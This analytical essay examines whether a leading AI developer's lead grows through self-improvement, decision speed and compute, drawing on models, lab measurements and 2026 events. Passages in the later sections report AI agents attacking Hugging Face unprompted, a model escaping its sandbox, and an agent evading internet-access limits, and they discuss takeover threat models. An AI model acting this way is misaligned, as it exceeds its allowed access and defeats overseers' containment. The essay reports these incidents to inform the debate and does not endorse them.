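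An incumbent could also run several models with different training, so that one weakness didn't affect them all. This would cost more, and the models might disagree, which would bring back some of the coordination problems that copying was supposed to solve. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses because they were trained on much of the same text, and a follower that distils the leader's model may copy some of its mistakes. If the incumbent used five very different models and a challenger stole one, the challenger could rehearse against only a fifth of the defence, though that would be enough if breaking into one part gave access to the others.

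## Whether self-improvement makes a lead grow

Copying tends to narrow a lead, but recursive self-improvement might widen it. A hypothetical case of two AI developers that can't copy each other helps show when it would.

Suppose two developers each have a capability, *Y*, that grows at the rate *kY^p*. The constant *k* is the same for both, and the power *p* describes how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If *p* is 1, a developer that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *p* is 2, it improves four times as fast, and if *p* is 0.5, about 1.4 times as fast.

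The leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1, with *k* = 1. When *p* is 2, a developer that starts at *Y*0 reaches *Y*(*t*) = *Y*0/(1 − *kY*0*t*) after *t* years. So after 0.9 years the leader is at 1.1/(1 − 0.99) = 110, and the follower is at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Power (*p*) | Leader after 0.9 years | Follower after 0.9 years | Lead in level | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.10 | 1.07 | 0.098 years |
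| 1 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.10 | 0.095 years |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 0.091 years |

Within each row, the lead in time stays the same, as it did for Kokotajlo's two cars. (The delay could change in the Nelson–Phelps example because the follower there could copy.) The lead in level, which started as a ratio of 1.1 in all three cases, depends on *p*. When *p* is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. With *p* at 0.5, for example, the two developers would be at about 122 and 121 after 20 years. When *p* is 1 the ratio stays fixed, and when *p* is above 1 it grows. Yudkowsky's chip engineers, who think twice as fast after every doubling, have a *p* of 2.

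So self-improvement makes a lead grow only if *p* is above 1, and then the lead grows in capability but not in time. With *p* at 2, the follower stays 33 days behind, but by the time the leader's capability reaches 110, it is 11 times the follower's. This growth can't continue indefinitely, since the leader's capability would become infinite after 0.91 years. If both developers hit a ceiling at 110, the follower would reach it 33 days after the leader, and the ratio of their capabilities would fall from 11 to 1 in that time.

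The two developers also share the same *k*, but real developers may not. A follower with a *k* of 1.2 would overtake the leader after about five and a half months despite starting 10% behind. An incumbent with most of the world's compute probably has a much higher *k* than a small challenger with a similar design, and that difference may matter more than their starting points.

### Whether one country could outgrow the world

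In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson applied the equation with *p* at 2 to whole economies. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. With AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Larger economies would then grow faster, and the largest could end up with over 99% of world output without attacking anyone. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

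Trade makes it harder for a leading country to extend its lead. Countries that trade freely grow as one unit, so if the United States had 25% of world output, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it with their combined 75%. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach about 70% of world output, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States has 25% of world output, and eight times that is 200%, which is impossible. The multiple makes sense only if we apply it to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73%, close to Davidson's figure.

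The result depends on how we measure Britain's rise. Angus Maddison estimates that Britain's share of world output grew from roughly 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870, which is only a threefold rise. The same rise would leave the United States with almost exactly half of world output. Britain never came near half, and its share was falling before the First World War as other countries industrialised. Its rise is a good precedent for a leader gaining share quickly, but not for one outgrowing the rest of the world.

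A country that stopped trading would also lose things it can't make, such as the machines for producing advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. Recovering would take about 1.6 doublings, which is nearly 50 years at the present pace but 19 months if output doubled every year. He thinks a leader might accept this loss, or threaten a break to get better terms of trade.

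He finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer, so he thinks the leader would have to stop its technology from spreading. This would lower the leader's output but raise its future share of world output. He thinks a coalition is most likely to restrict its technology this way. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output, and they could extend their controls on chip exports to AI itself. A small group that seized power in one country might also do it.

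A coalition's success would set a worrying precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises might prevent this. A single country wouldn't have this problem, because its government could stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

### Whether a much smaller country could do it

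In a discussion of the essay, a critic argued that Davidson had set the requirements too high. If AI progress were as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*, China or perhaps even Israel could outgrow the world from a six-month lead, provided there was no war or embargo. With superintelligence, a small country could earn huge sums from software and drugs, use them to buy raw materials, and build advanced robot factories while its rivals were still converting their old ones.

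Davidson accepted part of this. He guessed that six months in such a scenario might be worth a millionfold difference in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. That could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. But he expected the software gains to run out eventually, and followers to then get AI about as good as the leader's while there were still years of building robots and factories ahead.

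Their disagreement was therefore mostly about how fast factories can multiply. A country with 1% of the world's industrial capital would need to increase it 99-fold to match everyone else's, which takes about 6.6 doublings. At one doubling every three months, that would take about 20 months, far longer than its lead. At one doubling a month, the country could nearly catch up before its lead ended. Davidson agreed that the small country would win if it could pass half of the world's useful capital within six months, but thought it hard to know whether doubling times could fall below three months so soon. The critic gave a probability between 5% and 50% to the more extreme possibility that superintelligent AI builds microscopic machines in under three months.

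Other companies could also demand a share of the gains. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad deal and wait six months for the follower. The critic thought a superintelligence could hack the company, buy it or lure away its suppliers. Davidson replied persuasively that ASML built its factories from many years of those suppliers' output.

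The critic also conceded that if Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, the United States would catch up quickly. The critic therefore assumed that Israel got superintelligence first and that the Americans needed another six months. A small country could win under those assumptions, but having little compute makes that scenario unlikely.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

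All of this assumes that AI progress has a *p* above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what would make that true. It examines when progress becomes a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute.

Cunningham and colleagues' main tool is the elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. In the two-developer model, *p* is the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to capability. They apply the idea to algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to train a model of given ability. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.

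Algorithmic efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find more algorithms. The strength of the second effect is the product of its two elasticities. For example, if 1% more efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, the strength is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If past discoveries contribute another 0.3, the total is 0.9. Because this is below 1, progress slows down unless developers keep adding researchers or compute. If 1% more capability instead sped up discovery by 0.4%, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up by itself.

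Progress would therefore not necessarily accelerate even if AI did all the research. In industries from farming to semiconductors, past discoveries alone contribute well under 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI adds the second loop, which must be strong enough to make up the difference for progress to accelerate.

### A rough estimate of where AI stands

To estimate the total, Cunningham and colleagues restated the condition as requiring that the product of three numbers exceed 1. The first is the return to research, or how fast efficiency grows compared with research inputs. They set it at 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much efficiency raises capability. They used Epoch AI's data to set it at 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The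 third is how much each extra point raises research effort, which nobody has measured well.

For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and those points double research effort, which is just enough to keep the process going.

They then estimated the current value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic staff later reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% a point, the staff would have been more than nine times as productive.

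The fourfold figure is probably too high, and research also depends on compute, so 9% may overstate the present feedback. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of algorithmic progress for the best models that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, and the same formula gives very different thresholds across that range.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
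|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the threshold is only 7%, so 9% would exceed it. Other corrections raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of input is producing less progress than the calculation assumes.

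The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful for research, so the latest models may be contributing more. In a note on the paper, METR researchers who worked on it called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Below the threshold, a head start in algorithms fades, but an advantage in research inputs lasts, and self-improvement can multiply its effect even when it is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose one developer has twice as many researchers and experiments as another, and the figures above are right. The extra inputs eventually double its efficiency relative to the other developer's. The better AI that results adds another 0.56 of a doubling, because 0.087 × 6.5 is 0.56. That adds a further 0.32, and so on, until the total reaches about 2.3 doublings. The developer with twice the inputs therefore ends up with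 almost five times the efficiency, and the ratio stops growing.

### Whether compute gets in the way

These figures are based on steady feedback, but that feedback may weaken if research runs short of compute for experiments. As AI does more of the thinking, it can propose more experiments than anyone has the chips to run.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how far developers shift towards compute when it gets cheaper relative to salaries. If the elasticity is above 1, more research labour can replace compute, whereas if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops progress. The exception is if ideas become easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu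 consider fairly implausible.

One version of the model gave an elasticity of 2.58, and the other gave −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

Both estimates come from the same change in spending. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and developers spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that they could use it instead of people. But the best models also grew, so an experiment on one of the largest models became more expensive relative to salaries. If we count these experiments instead of raw compute, developers were spending more on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

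The data don't show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't end up in a released model. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could badly distort the results if the true ratio had changed over time.

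A compute bottleneck would help an incumbent that owns most of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. A developer with 10 units of compute gains from better algorithms until *A* reaches 10 and its capability is 100, but gains nothing after that. A challenger with 1 unit could never exceed 1. Real progress is less extreme, but one study they cite found that algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. That difference may simply reflect developers looking harder for methods that suit the large models they were building.

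If thinking can replace compute, a small challenger with a better research AI is a greater threat to the incumbent. The incumbent could still run more copies of its own AI, but its 99% share of the chips would no longer limit what the challenger could achieve.

A burst of self-improvement might also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two steps, and AI cuts the compute needed for one step by a factor of 100. The total falls to 50.5, and further gains on that step can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts. The lead in level could widen sharply during a spurt, and the follower could catch up afterward, as happens when both developers hit the ceiling at 110.

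They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as writing faster training code, from broad ones that raise economic output. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, so a company could get far ahead in AI research without its country getting any closer to the half of world output that Davidson's argument requires.

### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic's figures are the most detailed evidence on how much AI now contributes to AI research. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, not their value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code should still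 make researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good as the old, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. When asked to speed up the code that trains a small model, it made the code three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

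The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's choice over the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model five months older. Every case began with a human mistake, so the rise between models is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

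By September, Anthropic was reporting that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories and had Claude judge how automated each one was. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself. The percentage is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how much each one contributed to progress, so it can't be used as the missing number in the calculation.

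Staff surveys can't reliably show how much AI speeds up research. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. A 2025 METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, even though they believed they had worked faster.

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small outside team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's private results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively attributed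 about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

These results depend on how the scores are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The starting period may also have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. The tests also cover tasks with clear answers, on which AI improves most easily.

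METR estimated a higher speed-up than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the unreleased models rule out this interpretation. Public data can hide an acceleration while it is happening, as it can hide gaps between rivals.

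Other researchers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He has a point, but withholding the details also suits a company that wants to keep its lead. If rivals could easily adopt the methods for speeding up research with AI, publishing them would shrink the gap.

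Anthropic staff reported much larger gains than the company's measured progress suggests. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really had doubled from one model to the next, the 15% condition would be met as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. But METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them quickly, and making each employee 12 times as productive doesn't make the company 12 times as fast, since employees may all be waiting for the same chips.

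### Which kind of growth the evidence supports

A company can double its rate of progress without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Suppose capability doubles every 12 months and a follower is four months behind, so the leader is 1.26 times as capable. A new tool then halves the leader's doubling time, and the follower gets its own version four months later, when it reaches the same level. By then the leader is 1.59 times as capable, and the ratio stays there. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the ratio would keep rising.

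Before the METR report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. Those models could have sped up progress even if AI had contributed nothing to research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates the speed of progress from the strength of feedback, which it measures with a ratio similar to the reproduction number of an infection. The ratio is how much each improvement raises later research productivity, divided by how much harder further progress becomes. If an improvement would make research 10% more productive, and 60% of that benefit survives testing and reaches the next model, the gain is 6%. If progress has meanwhile become 8% harder, the ratio is 0.75, and the effect dies out over successive models. Above 1, improvements build on each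 other. More money or staff can speed up progress without changing the ratio.

Even when this number is above 1, a lead doesn't have to explode. In Burtsev's model, gains speed up research only once they are built into the next AI system, so they can multiply by at most this number in each development cycle. With a value of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a leader that was 10% more capable could be about 60% more capable after two years. That is a large gain, but far slower than the jump from 1.1 to 11 in the example at the start. The lead would grow faster if the cycle were shorter.

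The number can exceed 1 for an industry even when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose two developers each recover 0.6 of every improvement through their own research and 0.5 through the other's, which reaches them in papers, staff and shared tools. Together they recover 1.1, so progress they share builds on itself, but an advantage that only one of them has fades because the other soon gets much of it. A leader that cut itself off to protect its lead would recover only 0.6. Since that is below 1, secrecy would end the acceleration in this example.

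The evidence best supports strong feedback that is still below the point where a head start would grow by itself. The rough calibration gives 9% against 15%, the measured speed-up is about twofold, and people still do the most important parts of the research. I would not rely much on the gap between 9% and 15%, since one published estimate of algorithmic progress would reverse it. For now, a leader's advantage in compute and staff is a better reason than its head start in self-improvement to expect its lead to last.

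The earliest sign of a change would come from a better measurement of the missing number. A developer could randomly assign research teams a newer or an older model, give them equal compute, and compare their progress. If each extra point on the index raised research output by more than the threshold across several generations of models, the feedback would be strong enough. Progress that kept speeding up after compute and staff stopped growing would be more direct evidence.

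Comparing rivals would also help. If followers stayed four months behind while the leader's advantage in level grew with each generation, that would fit a *p* above 1. The comparison would have to include unreleased models and use a scale with meaningful ratios, which the present index lacks. It would also come late, because Burtsev finds that feedback can pass the critical point well before anyone can distinguish the result from ordinary fast progress.

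## How faster decisions change the contest between leader and rivals

A leader that never gets far ahead in capability might still win by acting before its rivals can respond. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist, gave the best-known account of this advantage. He described fighting as a cycle in which each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what it means, decides what to do and acts. Each action changes the situation, so the slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists.

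Boyd drew partly on the Korean War, in which American F-86 jets did well against Soviet MiG-15s, which could climb faster and fly higher. He thought the F-86 won because its pilot had a better view and could switch from one manoeuvre to another more quickly, though the pilots' training also mattered. Whole armies can also gain from deciding faster, but this wins outright only when the slower side can't survive its first defeats. In May 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, but German columns reached the Channel ten days after the invasion began, while French commanders were still planning counter-attacks from positions they had already lost. A year later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and its army stalled outside Moscow. The Soviet Union lost millions of soldiers but had enough land and people to keep fighting.

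All these commanders were people, so the faster side gained hours or days, and other countries still had years to notice a threat, find allies and rearm. Germany announced its rearmament in 1935, and the alliance that defeated it came together only in 1941. Such alliances often failed even with that much time, although their opponents' strength usually grew slowly.

Suppose a coalition takes 18 months to form. A leader whose strength doubles every ten years becomes only 1.1 times as strong in that time (2^(18/120)), so the coalition faces roughly the opponent it set out to stop. A leader whose strength doubles every four months becomes about 23 times as strong (2^(18/4)).

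Coalitions can form faster if their members have already agreed to cooperate. Napoleon escaped from Elba and landed in France on 1 March 1815, while the diplomats of his former enemies were meeting in Vienna. They signed a new alliance within 24 days of his landing, and their armies beat him at Waterloo within 109 days of it.

| Time to respond | Leader's growth if it doubles every ten years | Every year | Every four months |
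|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.1-fold | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |
| 109 days (Waterloo) | 1.02-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 24 days (the 1815 alliance) | 1.00-fold | 1.05-fold | 1.15-fold |

The leader's 23-fold growth matters most if the coalition gains strength slowly or plans its response around how strong the leader was at first. If the coalition's strength also doubles every four months, the ratio between the two sides stays the same.

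Faster thinking speeds up only some of what a leader needs. Suppose a new weapon takes 18 months, three for design and 15 for building factories and testing. An AI that designs 30 times as fast cuts the total to 15.1 months, so rivals lose less than three months of warning. If the weapon is a hacking program and writing it takes 17 of the 18 months, the total falls to about a month and a half. Rivals therefore have much less time to respond to software threats than to threats that need steel, chips or laboratory experiments.

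However, a rival can act without waiting for allies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a project looks likely to dominate other states, those states will sabotage it by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

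The Americans had years to decide. A government watching an AI project double its strength every four months would have to attack on early and doubtful evidence or miss its chance. Rapid growth could therefore make a leader less safe for a while, because its rivals know that their position will get worse if they wait.

### How fast AI works now

A software project from May 2026 illustrates how fast AI can work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and the job took 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or 33 times as long.

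Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and nobody did the job by hand for comparison. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Anthropic's coding program on his computer, which suggests that the new version was already running on many machines.

Writing the code took only a small part of the 11 days. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, producing 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. At that rate, the million or so lines that Sumner ended up adding would take about 13 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing at about two days, followed by about 12 hours fixing errors that stopped the code from compiling. Much of the remaining time went on getting the tests to pass. Some tests take more than a minute each, and the machine running them ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

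The pace also depended on Sumner. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the code, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the copies began to undo each other's work, so he had to change their instructions. He spent most of the 11 days reading what they produced and correcting the process, and he made the final decision to adopt the new version. The new version still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Willison points out that people waited much longer for Sumner's account of the project than the project took.

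The job also suited AI unusually well, because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and over a million automatic checks could be used to confirm that it did. A leader planning how to outmanoeuvre a rival has no such model to copy and no automatic way to check whether the plan works.

METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up for Anthropic as a whole, much smaller than the 33-fold gain on one job. The difference gives a rough idea of how much people, experiments and chips still hold AI back. According to Infobae, staff told METR that AI mostly assists their research and seldom carries it out alone. METR saw nothing likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding.

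Political institutions move more slowly still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. On 12 September he called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed him almost at once, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

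The White House and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord before the end of September. But on 30 November, 79 days after his first essay, Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of a law. Anything that doubles every four months grows about 1.6-fold in that time.

### What human checks cost

An aligned incumbent whose AI is as fast as its rival's can still decide more slowly, because it wants people to approve what the AI does. In a July 2025 talk on whether good values can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that this kind of handicap could remain even after researchers solve the technical problem of alignment. Some of the handicap comes from the values themselves, since an agent with good values may refuse to lie or steal, must protect fragile human bodies, and may stop to consider whether its plans are right. Carlsmith suggests that less reflective or less cautious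 agents could have an advantage even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

A challenger that acts without checks is a difficult case for the strategy-stealing argument, which relies on the incumbent being able to copy whatever works for the challenger. An incumbent can copy a trading method or a weapon, but if it also starts acting without checks, it may lose the control that made its AI trustworthy.

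Suppose an incumbent's AI needs one minute to observe, orient and decide, and a person then needs 59 minutes to approve each action. The incumbent can act 24 times a day, while a rival with an equally fast AI and no approval step can act 1,440 times. With 99 times the rival's compute, the incumbent could run 99 teams at once and take 2,376 actions a day, provided it had enough reviewers. The extra teams help with separate jobs, such as repairing different programs, but not in a single fight where each move depends on the reply to the last one. In that fight, the rival can make 60 moves in the hour the incumbent needs to make one.

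People can also be slow to observe. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. The attack lasted three days, and OpenAI says it needed another week to find that its agents were probably responsible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That is well under the 18 months our imaginary coalition needs.

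The incumbent could approve some actions in advance. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without an order, because a sailor would take too long to give one. But rules written in advance can lead to mistakes. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot missile batteries, relying on their computers' assessments, mistook a British jet and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Advance approval is safest for actions that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a computer from a network, and much riskier for attacks.

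AI reviewers could replace some of the human ones. Sumner had at least two copies of Claude review each piece of translated code, and they caught errors that would have crashed the program. But copies of the same model can share a blind spot, and he also had the million automatic checks. Nobody has comparable tests for whether a plan serves human interests. For now, the incumbent can probably check its software at close to AI speed, but not its strategy.

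Recklessness also hurts the rival, as the copies of Claude that undid each other's work show. An unaligned AI that acts 1,440 times a day will make many mistakes, and one of them might reveal its plans. The incumbent can be slower without losing if it survives the first attack and the rival then exposes itself, or if defence is easier than attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier at about 80%, but was discussing a distant future in which rivals compete for galaxies.

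Carlsmith doesn't think agreements alone will solve the problem. Two sides in an arms race may both prefer to stop, so each gains from a deal. But the agents he calls "locust-like", which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, have no reason to accept one. The alternative is to stop such agents from arising or becoming strong. He finds the powers this would require frightening, since whoever held them could suppress everyone else or stop the world from changing at all. Still, the more slowly an incumbent decides, the earlier it has to act, because it may not be able to react in time once a fast rival is strong.

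### Leaders that gave up time in 2026

Leading developers did slow themselves down in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The Indian Express reported that the pause lasted a little more than two weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September after more security failures. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* says one of OpenAI's agents had got around limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The company said the pause put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. It was still unclear after Amodei's November essay whether the pause had ended. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI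 decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

Anthropic acted without being forced to by an incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Meanwhile, its staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues.

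Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. But the piece accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

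These delays set the leaders back by less than their length suggests. Lifland (2026) modelled their effects for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In his model, the six-week delay to pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If a company stopped completely for six weeks while its rivals doubled their capability every four months, the rivals would gain about 30% on it. With a delay of two or three days, they would gain only 1 or 2%.

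Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up, because it delays the use of each new model in research. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day promise as hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Even if each wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, six waits would add only 84 days.

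Holding back a finished model can hurt a company more commercially than technically. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by not releasing Mythos between February and June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he makes a similar claim about earlier decisions. But a company can use an unreleased model in its own research, so it may lose customers by releasing late without much reducing its technical lead.

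The pauses show that leaders will give up weeks, and sometimes months of sales, to be safer. In his September essay, Amodei asks for much more. He believes that if developers slowed down and spent "an extra year or two" on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the danger. But if a leader stopped alone for a year while its rivals doubled every four months, it would fall behind by a factor of eight, and individual models usually stay in front for only weeks. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement necessary. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and leaves room for more caution.

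Amodei wants developers to slow down together, so that nobody loses a lead by being careful. But because followers copy the leader, the lead could shrink even if every developer's progress slowed equally. Without copying, the ratio between leader and follower would stay the same. In the Nelson–Phelps model, a follower with a catch-up rate of 2 settles at about 49% of the leader's level when the leader doubles every four months. If the leader slows to doubling every eight months and copying continues at the same rate, the follower settles at about 66%.

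A shared slowdown would therefore narrow the gap unless it also slowed copying. This may be why Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, combines a slowdown with limits on exports of advanced chips and stronger protection against theft and distillation. These measures slow the follower's catch-up, but rivals may take them as a reason to refuse the slowdown.

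Slower progress would give everyone more time to react. With a doubling time of eight months, the leader's strength would grow about fivefold, instead of 23-fold, in the 18 months a coalition took to form. An aligned incumbent would be less able to surprise others, but its human reviewers could more easily keep up with its AI.
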